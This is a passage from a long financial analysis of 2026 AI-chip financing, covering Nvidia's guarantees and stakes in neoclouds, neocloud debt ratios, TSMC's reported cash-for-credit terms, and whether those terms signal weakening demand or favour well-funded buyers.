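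| Circular financing | Nvidia sells processors to CoreWeave, a neocloud, and has agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of the computing power CoreWeave can't sell through 2032 | Lenders and shareholders, but Nvidia bears part of the loss |

Supplier credit is the hardest of these to separate from circular financing. Normally the buyer has to pay within a month or two, with money from elsewhere. If the seller keeps extending the deadline until the buyer has earned the money by using the product, the seller has in effect financed its own sale.

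Tunguz (2026) argues that Nvidia has moved in this direction. The average time it waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, which he attributes to longer payment terms for buyers outside the hyperscalers. Heavy invoicing late in the quarter could also explain the rise, as with TSMC's receivables.

A supplier with high margins can profit from circular financing even when the customer fails. Suppose a chip company invests $10 million in a neocloud, which borrows another $30 million from a bank and spends all $40 million on the chip company's processors. The processors cost $10 million to make, or a quarter of their sale price, which is about the same proportion as at Nvidia. If the neocloud collapses and its shares become worthless, the chip company still comes out $20 million ahead, while the bank is left with a bad loan.

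If the chip company had guaranteed the loan and the bank recovered $12 million by selling the processors, the chip company would owe the bank $18 million and be only $2 million ahead. If the processors sold for less than $10 million, it would lose money on the whole deal. Guarantees are therefore the riskier kind of support, although the supplier pays nothing when it signs them.

This assumes the chip company had no other buyer. In a shortage, it could have sold the same processors to a company with its own money and earned $30 million without the risk.

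### How much neoclouds owe

Analysts often measure a company's debt as a multiple of its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). EBITDA is a rough guide to how much cash the business produces before it pays lenders or replaces equipment. Net debt is what the company owes lenders minus its cash.

Four listed neoclouds have net debt of about 7.5 times EBITDA in 2026, compared with about 0.1 times for six large technology companies, according to brokers' figures reported by 东方财富网. The article does not name the brokers or the companies. One heavily indebted firm could account for much of the difference in such a small sample, but a gap this wide would probably also appear in a different sample.

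A neocloud with debt of 7.5 times its annual EBITDA would need seven and a half years to repay it, even if it paid no interest and bought nothing new. AI processors may not earn money for that long. Interest of about 13% on that debt would use up all the EBITDA. *Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that the yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% in October. CoreWeave doesn't pay that rate on all its debt, which stood at $35 billion in June, but the yield indicates roughly what it would pay on new unsecured borrowing.

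The ratio makes a fast-growing neocloud look somewhat worse than it is, because the company borrows for data centers before they earn anything. Suppose a neocloud owes $15 billion and has EBITDA of $2 billion a year. If data centers already under construction add $1.5 billion to annual EBITDA, the ratio falls from 7.5 to 4.3 without the company repaying any debt. That improvement depends on the sites opening on time and customers renting them.

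In the same brokers' figures, liabilities were 84% of assets for neoclouds in 2025 and 45% for the large technology companies. At 84%, a company would owe more than it owned if its assets lost more than 16% of their value. A processor written off evenly over six years loses 17% of its book value in the first year, so a neocloud has to keep repaying debt or raising new equity to stop its ratio of liabilities to assets from rising.

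CICC, a Chinese investment bank cited in the same article, expects any squeeze to hit weak borrowers rather than the whole market. Many neoclouds use delayed-draw term loans, which pay out in stages as a project proceeds and are usually secured by processors and customer contracts. CICC thinks the cost of these secured loans may rise less than yields on unsecured debt. But if the parent company's credit worsens, banks may tighten the terms for its next project. Construction delays would add to the strain by postponing the income needed to repay the loans.

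### How a default could reach TSMC

The trouble would probably start when a neocloud's customer, such as a large AI startup, stopped paying for computing power. The neocloud could miss a loan payment, and its banks could refuse to release the next stage of the loan. The neocloud would then have to cancel servers it had ordered but not yet received.

The server maker would be left with finished or half-built racks, and it might still owe Nvidia for the processors. If another cloud company wanted the racks, the server maker would sell them late, perhaps at a discount, and the problem would spread no further. If nobody did, the server maker would order fewer processors and might pay Nvidia late.

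Nvidia would then have more processors than it could sell, and would want fewer wafers. It could not simply cancel all its orders, because by October it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This total also covers suppliers other than TSMC, but it means Nvidia would bear much of the loss from a sudden fall in demand before its suppliers did.

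Of the three ways TSMC could be affected, the most likely is that Nvidia orders less in later years, leaving TSMC with factories it built for orders that never came. Credit limits don't protect TSMC against this. Nvidia might also ask to cancel or postpone wafers already in production, which would lead to a negotiation over who pays. The chance that Nvidia fails to pay its bills is remote, because in July it owed its suppliers a total of $15.1 billion and had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities.

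Each step also makes the immediate loss smaller. As an illustration, if a neocloud cancelled $5 billion of servers that nobody else wanted, and Nvidia's products made up 70% of the price, Nvidia would lose $3.5 billion in sales. Its production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so it would save roughly $875 million. If half of those savings, also an illustrative share, came from buying less from TSMC, TSMC would lose about $440 million in sales, or 9 cents for each dollar of cancelled servers.

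Custom chips involve fewer companies between TSMC and the final buyer, so a cancellation would hit the ASIC designer directly. Hyperscalers commission most of these chips, but OpenAI, which depends on outside investors, is developing one with Broadcom. If OpenAI canceled, Broadcom's large cash flow would help protect TSMC.

### Whether the terms target debt-financed chips

The reported credit limits are badly suited to restraining purchases made with borrowed money. Most neoclouds buy Nvidia's processors, and TSMC would set the limit by assessing Nvidia's finances, which are excellent. A neocloud with debt of 7.5 times EBITDA could therefore order processors from Nvidia, and TSMC would make the wafers on ordinary credit. Alchip, by contrast, had to pay cash for chips whose final buyer had hardly any debt.

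The terms may even increase the borrowing behind chip orders, because a designer might take out a bank loan to pay TSMC earlier. The loan would shift the risk of nonpayment from TSMC to the designer's bank.

TSMC's checks on data centers are a more suitable tool because they cover the sites where the processors will go, whoever orders them. If TSMC doubted that some neoclouds could finish their buildings, it could give Nvidia fewer wafers than Nvidia requested, though Nvidia could still supply those neoclouds and send less to other customers. When assessing Nvidia's credit, TSMC could also count Nvidia's guarantees as potential debts. Neither step has appeared in the reporting.

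TSMC more plausibly set its terms to protect itself against its own customers' debts than to target neoclouds. Concern about circular financing may have made it more careful in general, but a policy aimed at neoclouds would have applied to Nvidia first.

### Nvidia's investments and guarantees

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. Nolan reports that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI model makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its shareholdings were worth $93.9 billion. That figure overstates how much cash the companies received, because the shares had gained $23.7 billion in value in six months.

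Those gains also made up about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax, so if AI companies lost value, Nvidia's profit would fall even before its sales did. Nvidia spent a total of $87.7 billion on share purchases, buybacks and dividends, more than the $74.4 billion its operations brought in. The bond sale covered the difference.

Press reports give very different totals for Nvidia's support because they count different things.

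| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $36 billion | Commitments to cloud companies listed in its filings |
| Up to $105 billion | Guarantees of leases for OpenAI's data centers in Ohio |
| Up to $164.5 billion | Guarantees and other commitments that support new data centers |
| $540 billion | All commitments to suppliers and customers |

The $36 billion figure comes from *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting. According to Hudson Labs, the Ohio guarantees last 20 years and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. The $164.5 billion figure comes from The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which added to it more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest directly in AI cloud providers. If The Information's count includes the Ohio leases, as seems likely, well over half of the "neocloud"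 money supports OpenAI.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the largest figure, $540 billion. This figure is also the most misleading, because $390 billion of it is what Nvidia has promised to pay its own suppliers. The remaining $150 billion or so is for customers.

The guarantees raise the income a neocloud can count on in a bad year, so banks will lend it more. In July, Nvidia began offering to rent neoclouds' unused capacity at a fixed rate. Suppose a neocloud would earn $1 billion a year from a full data center, but its bank worries that customers might rent only 40% of it. The bank wants income to be at least 1.25 times the loan payments, so $400 million of income supports payments of $320 million. If Nvidia promises to rent the empty 60% at half price, income in a bad year rises to $700 million, which supports payments of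 $560 million. The neocloud can then borrow 75% more and may also get a lower interest rate.

Nvidia also joined a $500 billion financing platform with six institutional partners and may backstop up to $125 billion of it, according to *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026). Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders such as Blackstone finance CoreWeave's projects because they know Nvidia has promised in writing to back them. Nvidia's direct investments, by contrast, help pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance, according to Parekh.

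The weakness of the arrangement is that Nvidia would have to honor many guarantees at once, when demand for computing power was low and its sales of new processors were falling.

### The pullback that began in August

Nvidia became more cautious well before Huang resigned. According to the *Journal*, as relayed by Dina, Huang and his finance chief, Colette Kress, started to question the return on some deals about a month after announcing the financing program in July. In August Nvidia reduced its commitment to the Ohio project. Gioino mentions talks over a $250 billion backstop for the site, so the $105 billion cap may be the result. By the end of the month Nvidia had paused some deals in progress.

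Nvidia's public statements in August gave the opposite impression. Huang told investors that his only regret was not investing "more and sooner", according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). Kress said Nvidia planned to support the credit of another leading AI lab for nearly two gigawatts of computing capacity. At the same cost per gigawatt as the Ohio guarantees, that would be almost $50 billion. Nvidia seems to have been choosing its deals more carefully rather than withdrawing. Dina reported that in October it was still in talks to support Firmus, a neocloud whose stock market listing had failed.

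Huang also told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory on order than it needed. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to support neoclouds, which depend on its chips, while hyperscalers can commission their own. Yet Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose by another $111 billion in the following quarter, so either other buyers took up the surplus or Nvidia expected them to.

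At a meeting in Berlin in October, Huang told the heads of several neoclouds to get paid upfront by their customers. He said he could give all the capacity to Elon Musk instead, according to people who heard him and spoke to the *Journal*. TSMC reportedly asks chip designers for something similar. A neocloud that collects a year's rent in advance needs a smaller loan, and Nvidia is less likely to have to pay under a guarantee. But the startup renting the computers must then find the cash, and if it comes from Nvidia, Nvidia is still exposed through its funding of the startup instead of through the guarantee.

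When Huang resigned on 12 November, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 9% and Nebius's by 16%, although Nebius had also issued a weak forecast that day. Kress became interim chief executive, and startups expected even less support from her. Sentiment improved when Huang returned on 23 November, and investors told Nolan they expected Nvidia to keep acting as the industry's lender.

These are expectations, and Nolan doesn't report that Nvidia has revived any paused deal or dropped the advice about upfront payment. Huang had started the pullback, so there is little reason to assume that his return restored July's terms. Shilov's figures imply about $150 billion in commitments to customers in October, no higher than The Information's count for July. The two counts may differ in what they include, but they are consistent with Nvidia having stopped expanding its support.

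### TSMC's own stakes in AI companies

TSMC has begun to invest in AI companies too. On 10 November its board approved buying up to $500 million of Anthropic's common shares at their listing price, and up to $500 million of OpenAI's preferred stock. It also approved an investment company that can invest up to $500 million in chip startups and, for the first time, TSMC's own suppliers. Parekh's *TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In* (2026) presents this as TSMC filling the gap Huang left at Nvidia, but the board voted two days before he resigned.

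Both labs are designing their own chips and already rent computers that use TSMC-made processors. Buying their shares therefore has the form of circular financing, through one or two intermediaries. Kevin Zhang, who runs TSMC's global sales, told Nikkei Asia that the investments were part of a "reinforcing loop" that would build a bigger ecosystem, while critics of circular financing describe the same loop as the problem.

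The sums are too small to pay for many chips. The two stakes together would cost about as much as TSMC's operations bring in in three days, and Nvidia planned to invest ten times as much in Anthropic alone. TSMC also isn't guaranteeing anyone's debts, so it can't lose more than it invests.

Investing in an AI lab can be consistent with demanding cash from the lab's chip designer. A supplier that gives 30 days' credit can at best be paid in full, and at worst loses most of the bill. A shareholder can lose everything but may make several times the original investment. It can therefore be sensible to buy shares in a risky company while refusing it unsecured credit. TSMC's stake in a lab also doesn't raise the designer's credit limit unless the lab passes the money on to the designer.

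The conflict would be more serious if the new investment company bought shares in chip startups that order directly from TSMC. If TSMC invested $20 million in a startup and then demanded $20 million in cash for wafers, the startup would be paying with TSMC's money, and TSMC would record a sale. TSMC already has some experience with such investments, having set up a fund of about $200 million in 2021 to help startups use its advanced technology. A fund of that size is too small to noticeably inflate TSMC's revenue.

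### Memory makers and the telecom precedent

The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix face a similar choice. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, reports that people in the industry are discussing possible financial support for AI customers. Support might protect future orders, but it would also expose the memory makers to their customers' bad investments. Neither company has announced such a program.

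The memory makers have less reason than Nvidia to finance demand for AI chips. Like TSMC, they supply both Nvidia and the makers of competing custom chips, so they gain little if one beats the other. But Samsung and SK Hynix compete with each other and with the American company Micron, and memory prices have often collapsed when supply caught up with demand. They therefore have more to fear from a slump than TSMC does, and perhaps more temptation to prevent one by financing demand themselves.

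Around 2000, telecom equipment makers lent new phone and internet companies the price of their equipment, because these companies wanted to build networks but had little cash. Lucent, the largest American supplier, had about $8 billion in customer financing commitments in 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent around $700 million. Lucent lost $16.2 billion in fiscal 2001, and by fiscal 2002 its revenue had fallen by more than half, to $12.3 billion.

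Relative to sales, Nvidia's support for customers is larger than Lucent's was. The $164.5 billion equals about 39% of the revenue Nvidia was on course to report for the fiscal year ending in January 2027. But Nvidia is far more profitable. If it had to pay the full amount and recovered nothing, the cost would be less than eight months of operating profit at the July quarter's rate. Lucent's operations brought in little cash even in good years. Nvidia's profitability is only partly reassuring, because the guarantees would fall due when its profits were lower.

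JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts for Lucent and its competitors, is a better comparison for TSMC. It hadn't lent to phone companies, but when they stopped building, its sales fell from $3.2 billion in fiscal 2001 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2002. Strict credit terms might have prevented some unpaid bills, but not the lost orders.

### Weak demand or a shortage of capital

Nvidia's recent growth partly supports the critics. In the quarter to October, its data center sales to customers other than hyperscalers rose 195% from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to hyperscalers rose about 71% to $60.1 billion. More than half of the growth therefore came from the group that includes the companies that most often need Nvidia's help. If many of those companies could not have borrowed without a guarantee, part of the demand depends on Nvidia's own judgment of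 it.

The size of that part is hard to estimate. Nvidia's purchases of shares in the first half of its fiscal year equaled 24% of its revenue, so even if every dollar had come back as orders, most of the revenue would have come from elsewhere. The share could still be higher than 24%, because a dollar of equity can support several dollars of loans, as in the earlier example, and guarantees can support loans without any investment. But the faster-growing group also includes industrial companies and other businesses that may have received nothing from Nvidia.

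The defense of the financing is that many neoclouds have customers but no long record of borrowing, and that banks are slow to lend against a new kind of asset. A guarantee from a company that understands the processors can then help neoclouds finance computers that people want to use. One investor told Nolan that Huang had allowed Nvidia to supply young companies that otherwise had no access to computing power. Hyperscalers, which hardly depend on debt, were also buying much more than a year earlier. Their purchases are only partly independent evidence of demand, because they rent some of their computers to the same AI labs that Nvidia funds.

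*Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 70% in its next fiscal year, while analysts had expected 44%. The forecast also includes orders from customers that Nvidia supports, so it doesn't settle the argument.

In a shortage, financing mostly affects which customers get the processors. If Huang was right that Musk would have taken all the neoclouds' capacity, Nvidia would have sold about as much in 2026 without supporting any customers. Because of the shortage, circular financing probably accounts for little of TSMC's current production. The risk is greater for the factories TSMC is building for 2028 and 2029. Supply may have caught up with demand by then, and TSMC could need orders that exist only because of a guarantee to fill a production line.

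The clearest sign of weak demand would be Nvidia paying for large amounts of computing power that neoclouds could not rent out. Nvidia has promised to pay for CoreWeave's unrented capacity through 2032, so its filings should eventually show whether customers or Nvidia are paying for the machines.

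## What the terms could change, and whether they signal weaker demand

In late November 2026, AI前线 described TSMC's reported demand for cash as one of several precautions suppliers were taking in case an AI bubble burst. On that reading, the terms are a sign that demand could weaken. Other commentators expect the terms to shift scarce wafers toward rich buyers, which could happen even if demand stays strong.

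### The argument that demand is weakening

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Sellers tighten credit when they expect more customers to default.
2. TSMC has tightened its credit.
3. Customers that make or use AI chips would default because too few people want what they sell.
4. Demand for AI chips is therefore weakening.

The first premise is often true, but sellers also tighten credit when they are short of cash, which TSMC isn't, or when they have more buyers than goods. In a shortage, a seller loses little money by setting strict terms. Suppose TSMC charges $20,000 for a wafer that costs $6,800 to make, which matches its gross margin of about 66%. A customer asks for credit, and there is a 10% chance that it will default and leave 60% of the bill unpaid.

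| | Factory with idle machines | Full factory |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment TSMC can expect from this customer | $18,800 | $18,800 |
| What TSMC gives up by serving it | $6,800 in production costs | $20,000 from a safer customer |
| Result of granting credit | $12,000 gain | $1,200 loss |

If its machines were idle, TSMC would gain from filling the order even if the customer were certain to default, because it would still recover $8,000. A seller with margins this high therefore has a reason to loosen credit in a slump, as telecom equipment makers did when they lent to their customers around 2000. Strict terms are at least as consistent with a full factory as with a fear of falling demand.

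The second premise is unconfirmed, and fast-growing chip designers may be reaching credit limits that TSMC set years ago. If so, the strain comes from rising orders, which contradicts the argument's conclusion that demand is weakening.

The third premise is mistaken because how much customers want is separate from how likely they are to pay. Suppose customers order 150 units from a foundry that can make 100, and 30 of those units are for companies with doubtful finances. If all of those companies failed, the foundry would still have orders for 120 units, enough to keep its factory full. In this example, output would fall only if such companies accounted for more than a third of orders. The margin is smaller if some customers have inflated their orders to get a larger share of the supply.

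Doubts about payment can still lead to weak demand later. An AI lab's users may want more computing power than the lab can afford, and once investors stop covering the difference, the lab orders less. So the terms could be a sensible response to a risk in 2028 while providing almost no evidence about demand in 2026.

### What TSMC's orders and sales show

On 23 November Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said he had not seen customers adjust their orders or shipments because of recent "short-term events" and that long-term demand was not weakening, the Central News Agency reported. He spoke after Taiwan's premier met representatives of industry and finance. According to DIGITIMES, the meeting was meant to protect confidence in the economy.

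Hou was in a position to know about orders, and an executive of a listed company takes a risk by misstating them. But he was speaking at an event designed to reassure people. He also chairs the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association and forecast that the whole industry's output would grow by more than 40% in 2026, so he may have meant other companies' customers too. The news agency's account doesn't mention the credit terms.

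Orders also lag behind changes in demand. By 9 November, many of Taiwan's exporters already had orders for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026). A customer with doubts about demand in late 2027 would have had little reason to cancel orders by 23 November, and cancelling during a shortage would risk its place in the queue.

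TSMC's sales are weak evidence for the same reason. October revenue was a record NT$586.9 billion, up 59.7% from a year earlier. In *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, 黃 (2026) attributes the increase partly to AI chips and partly to Apple stocking up on new iPhones. TSMC published the figure on 10 November, six days before the credit report.

TSMC had not published its November revenue by 5 December. It usually publishes each month's revenue around the tenth of the following month. To reach its fourth-quarter forecast, it needs to average between NT$538 billion and NT$570 billion a month in November and December. November revenue in that range would confirm that deliveries were on schedule, but TSMC started making most of those wafers months before anyone reported the credit terms.

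TSMC's forecast dates from 15 October, and the company doesn't seem to have updated it since. The midpoint of $53.3 billion was 14% above third-quarter revenue and about 6% above what analysts had expected, according to 张's transcript.

TSMC has added to its building plans, though. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported that Wei announced another $100 billion of investment at the company's Arizona site on 4 December, while President Trump was visiting. That brings the potential total to $365 billion, or about six years of spending at TSMC's 2026 rate. TSMC would be unlikely to volunteer such a sum if it expected a slump, but it also has political reasons to announce investment in the United States, and it can slow a program this long if demand falls short.

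### The fall in AI shares

AI shares were already falling a month before the report on TSMC's credit terms. *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the selloff on 15 October, when Samsung, SK Hynix and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron fell sharply. 박 attributes the selling to talk of slowing down AI development, doubts about how companies would fund and profit from their data centers, and fears of higher US interest rates.

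By 23 November, shares in companies linked to data center construction had lost $4.2 trillion in value, according to a media estimate cited by AI前线. Other events could have contributed to the fall, including Huang's resignation on 12 November and the new export rules on 19 November. Taiwan's economy minister blamed the turbulence on the events at Nvidia and the US midterm elections.

The report about TSMC's credit terms and the fall in shares may also have a common cause. Accounts of the report linked TSMC's caution to circular financing, which also worried investors. That worry could have led TSMC to tighten its terms and investors to sell, even if no investor had read the report.

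One could look for an effect by comparing the shares of GUC and Alchip with those of other Taiwanese chip companies just after the news came out. The report should have hurt these two more than Nvidia, which is unlikely to reach a credit limit. The right trading day to examine is uncertain, because the earliest known summary appeared about an hour after Taiwan's stock market closed on 16 November, and the newspaper may have published its story before that. A week later MediaTek's shares rose by the maximum allowed in one day, according to a Newtalk headline, which would be unlikely if investors were still alarmed about the terms.

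The fall on 4 December had a clearer trigger, a *Wall Street Journal* report the previous evening that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Investors took this as a reason to doubt that AI companies could pay for all the chips they planned to buy. TSMC's American-listed shares fell 3% that morning, and Nvidia's and AMD's fell 4%. Moadel (2026), in *Trump Heads to TSMC's Arizona Plant Today*, attributes the difference to Nvidia and AMD both designing chips for OpenAI, whereas TSMC manufactures for every designer. TSMC's shares were still up 20% for the year.

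### Why the server price rises are a separate matter

AI前线 combined TSMC's terms with a story about AI server sellers. The British trading firm XTX Markets agreed to buy $549 million of servers from Dell at a fixed price and paid an extra $5 million to guarantee that price. Shortly before delivery, Dell asked for at least $62 million to $70 million more, or 11% to 13% of the contract, and XTX sued.

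The *Financial Times*, as relayed by AI前线, reported that HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, like Dell, had raised prices months after signing contracts, in some cases by 45%. The main cause was the price of memory, which had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to JPMorgan. Server makers have thin margins, so a rise in the cost of parts can quickly turn a fixed-price sale into a loss. If a maker expects to earn $5 on a $100 server that contains $10 of memory, and the price of memory doubles before delivery, the maker loses $5.

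Dell wanted a higher price for the same servers, whereas TSMC reportedly wants the same amount paid sooner. A customer's finances determine whether TSMC requires early payment, but they didn't explain Dell's demand, since XTX could evidently afford the original price.

The price rises probably burden a buyer with a fixed budget more than paying early does. If servers cost 30% more, a $1 billion loan buys 23% fewer of them. Paying for wafers five months early with money borrowed at 6% a year adds 2.5% to their cost.

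Most of the trading firms that received higher bills paid them, which also counts against the claim that demand is weak. One person involved said, "We've never said no." But these firms are unusually profitable, and a neocloud that relies on loans might have to refuse.

### The argument that cash terms favor rich buyers

The second argument is that a customer over its credit limit has to find cash, and some customers order less because they can't raise it or can do so only at a high interest rate. TSMC then allocates the wafers to customers who can pay. Industry sources cited by 东方财富网 expect large AI projects to get advanced wafers first and small ones to find it much harder to get them. Faisal likewise expects customers with thin balance sheets to scale back or delay.

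In a shortage, another customer will almost certainly take any wafers that become available. It is less clear which customers would be unable to raise the cash, and project size is a poor predictor.

If Alchip orders a hyperscaler's custom chip, TSMC assesses Alchip's credit, and the order might exceed Alchip's limit by $100 million. The hyperscaler could easily advance that sum. For the chip's next generation, it could hire Broadcom or order from TSMC itself. The hyperscaler would get its wafers in each case, but Alchip might lose the business.

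Something similar happened in Chile when a regulation limited how long a large retailer could take to pay some of its small suppliers. *Financial Contracting and Organizational Form* (Emily Breza and Andres Liberman, 2017) found that the retailer became 11% less likely to buy from them and moved some purchasing to its own subsidiaries. The large buyer was losing credit from small sellers, the reverse of TSMC's position, but in both cases a rule about payment gives a large company a reason to do without a small one.

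OpenAI, a well-funded AI lab, is developing its chip with Broadcom, so TSMC would assess Broadcom's credit, and the limit would probably not matter. Broadcom would have to decide how much credit to give OpenAI.

If a lab ordered directly, cash terms could even help it. A lab with $10 billion in the bank that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns could easily pay for $1 billion of wafers today. If it did, it would have only $2 billion left seven months later, when the packaged chips arrive. A supplier that offered only credit might turn the lab away, but one that accepts cash can fill the order without relying on the lab's next funding round.

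A startup ordering its first chip, with no revenue, would probably get little credit from TSMC under any rules. If its credit limit is already zero, a demand for cash above the limit changes nothing. Its first order is also small, and it can make prototypes cheaply by sharing a wafer with other companies' designs.

The startup runs into difficulty when its chip sells well. If orders rise from $30 million to $300 million, it has to find ten times as much cash before it has collected much from its own customers. Investors may provide the cash, since the orders prove there is demand for the chip, but raising it takes months, and another company may take the capacity in the meantime.

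The argument therefore best fits companies in the middle, meaning chip designers and successful startups whose orders have outgrown their finances and whose clients won't help them pay. A small project with a rich backer is in a better position than a large project without one.

Only a small share of TSMC's capacity could change hands. If all its Taiwanese customers, which provide about 6% of its revenue, had to cut their orders by a fifth, they would free about 1.2% of TSMC's output by value, or about $640 million a quarter at the fourth quarter's level of revenue. The hyperscalers behind some of those orders would then try to place them another way. The freed wafers would add little to Nvidia's supply, but losing them could badly hurt a chip designer's results for the year.

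### Whether Samsung or Intel is a real alternative

A customer that can't meet TSMC's terms could in principle go to Samsung or Intel, the other companies that make the most advanced chips for outside designers. A foundry with idle machines has good reason to give generous credit, as the wafer example showed. There is no public evidence that either company has offered easier terms to win customers from TSMC.

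Large customers have moved to other foundries before. In July 2025 Samsung announced a contract worth about $16.5 billion through 2033, and Elon Musk confirmed that it was for Tesla's next AI chip. The deal shows that a buyer with enough engineers and time can choose another foundry, though Musk wasn't trying to avoid a credit limit.

Time is the main obstacle to switching foundries for everyone else. Redesigning and retesting a chip for another foundry can easily take more than a year, and a designer whose wafers are due next quarter can borrow money much faster. A startup that hasn't begun its layout can more easily choose another foundry, so the smallest customers may have the most realistic alternative.

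A cheaper wafer may not produce cheaper chips. Suppose a rival charges 20% less per wafer, but only 60% of its chips work, compared with 80% at TSMC. Each working chip would then cost about 7% more than one from TSMC. Packaging further limits customers' choice of supplier. According to 张's transcript, Wei said he thought no other company was yet mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's biggest.

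TSMC's managers don't want to lose customers to rivals. Its finance chief told CNBC in July that the company does not plan to "leave any food on the table" (*TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand*, 2026). In June, Wei dismissed concerns that South Korea would overtake Taiwan's AI supply chain (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Musk's factory project, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. Such an arrangement could increase the supply of wafers without giving customers another seller to bargain with.

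If the terms drove away many customers that would otherwise have paid, TSMC would be helping its competitors improve. It can reduce that risk by making exceptions for promising small companies, which would cost little while their orders are small.

### Research on suppliers that withdraw credit

Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan's *Trade Credit* (1997) used a survey of more than 3,000 small American firms and found that firms relied more on credit from their suppliers when they couldn't get enough from banks. It argued that suppliers have advantages over banks as lenders because they learn about a customer's business through its orders, can take back unpaid goods and resell them, and gain from future sales if the customer survives.

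TSMC knows a lot about its customers, because they share their product plans with it years ahead. But it mostly can't resell chips that a customer fails to pay for, since a custom chip is useless to anyone else. It also gains less from keeping a customer in business during a shortage, when another would soon replace one that failed. So TSMC has less reason to lend to a struggling customer than most of the suppliers in that survey had.

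Emilia Garcia-Appendini and Judit Montoriol-Garriga found in *Firms as Liquidity Providers* (2013) that suppliers with plenty of cash lent more to their customers during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. TSMC has far more cash than it needs, but it is reportedly demanding cash for orders above customers' credit limits instead of lending more. This is most likely because TSMC was turning buyers away in 2026, whereas suppliers in 2008 were struggling to find them.

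Anna Costello's *Credit Market Disruptions and Liquidity Spillover Effects in the Supply Chain* (2020) examines suppliers whose banks had cut their lending. Those suppliers gave their customers less credit and sold them less, and the customers became more likely to default and employed fewer people. A chip designer that can't replace TSMC's credit could suffer in the same way, with fewer chips to sell and less income to support its next loan.

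The comparison fails in two ways. In a recession, when a customer can't pay for goods, the supplier may produce less. In a shortage, another customer takes the wafers, so the same number of chips gets made and the harm falls on the customer that lost its place. The customers Costello studied also lost credit when banks everywhere were lending less, whereas MediaTek had sold its interest-free bonds less than three months before the TSMC report.

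That second difference depends on investors remaining willing to fund GUC and Alchip. At the 23 November meeting where Hou spoke, participants asked the government to ensure that market turmoil didn't stop smaller companies from raising money. If GUC and Alchip could no longer sell shares or convertible bonds on reasonable terms, they would be much closer to the position of Costello's customers, even with TSMC's factories full.
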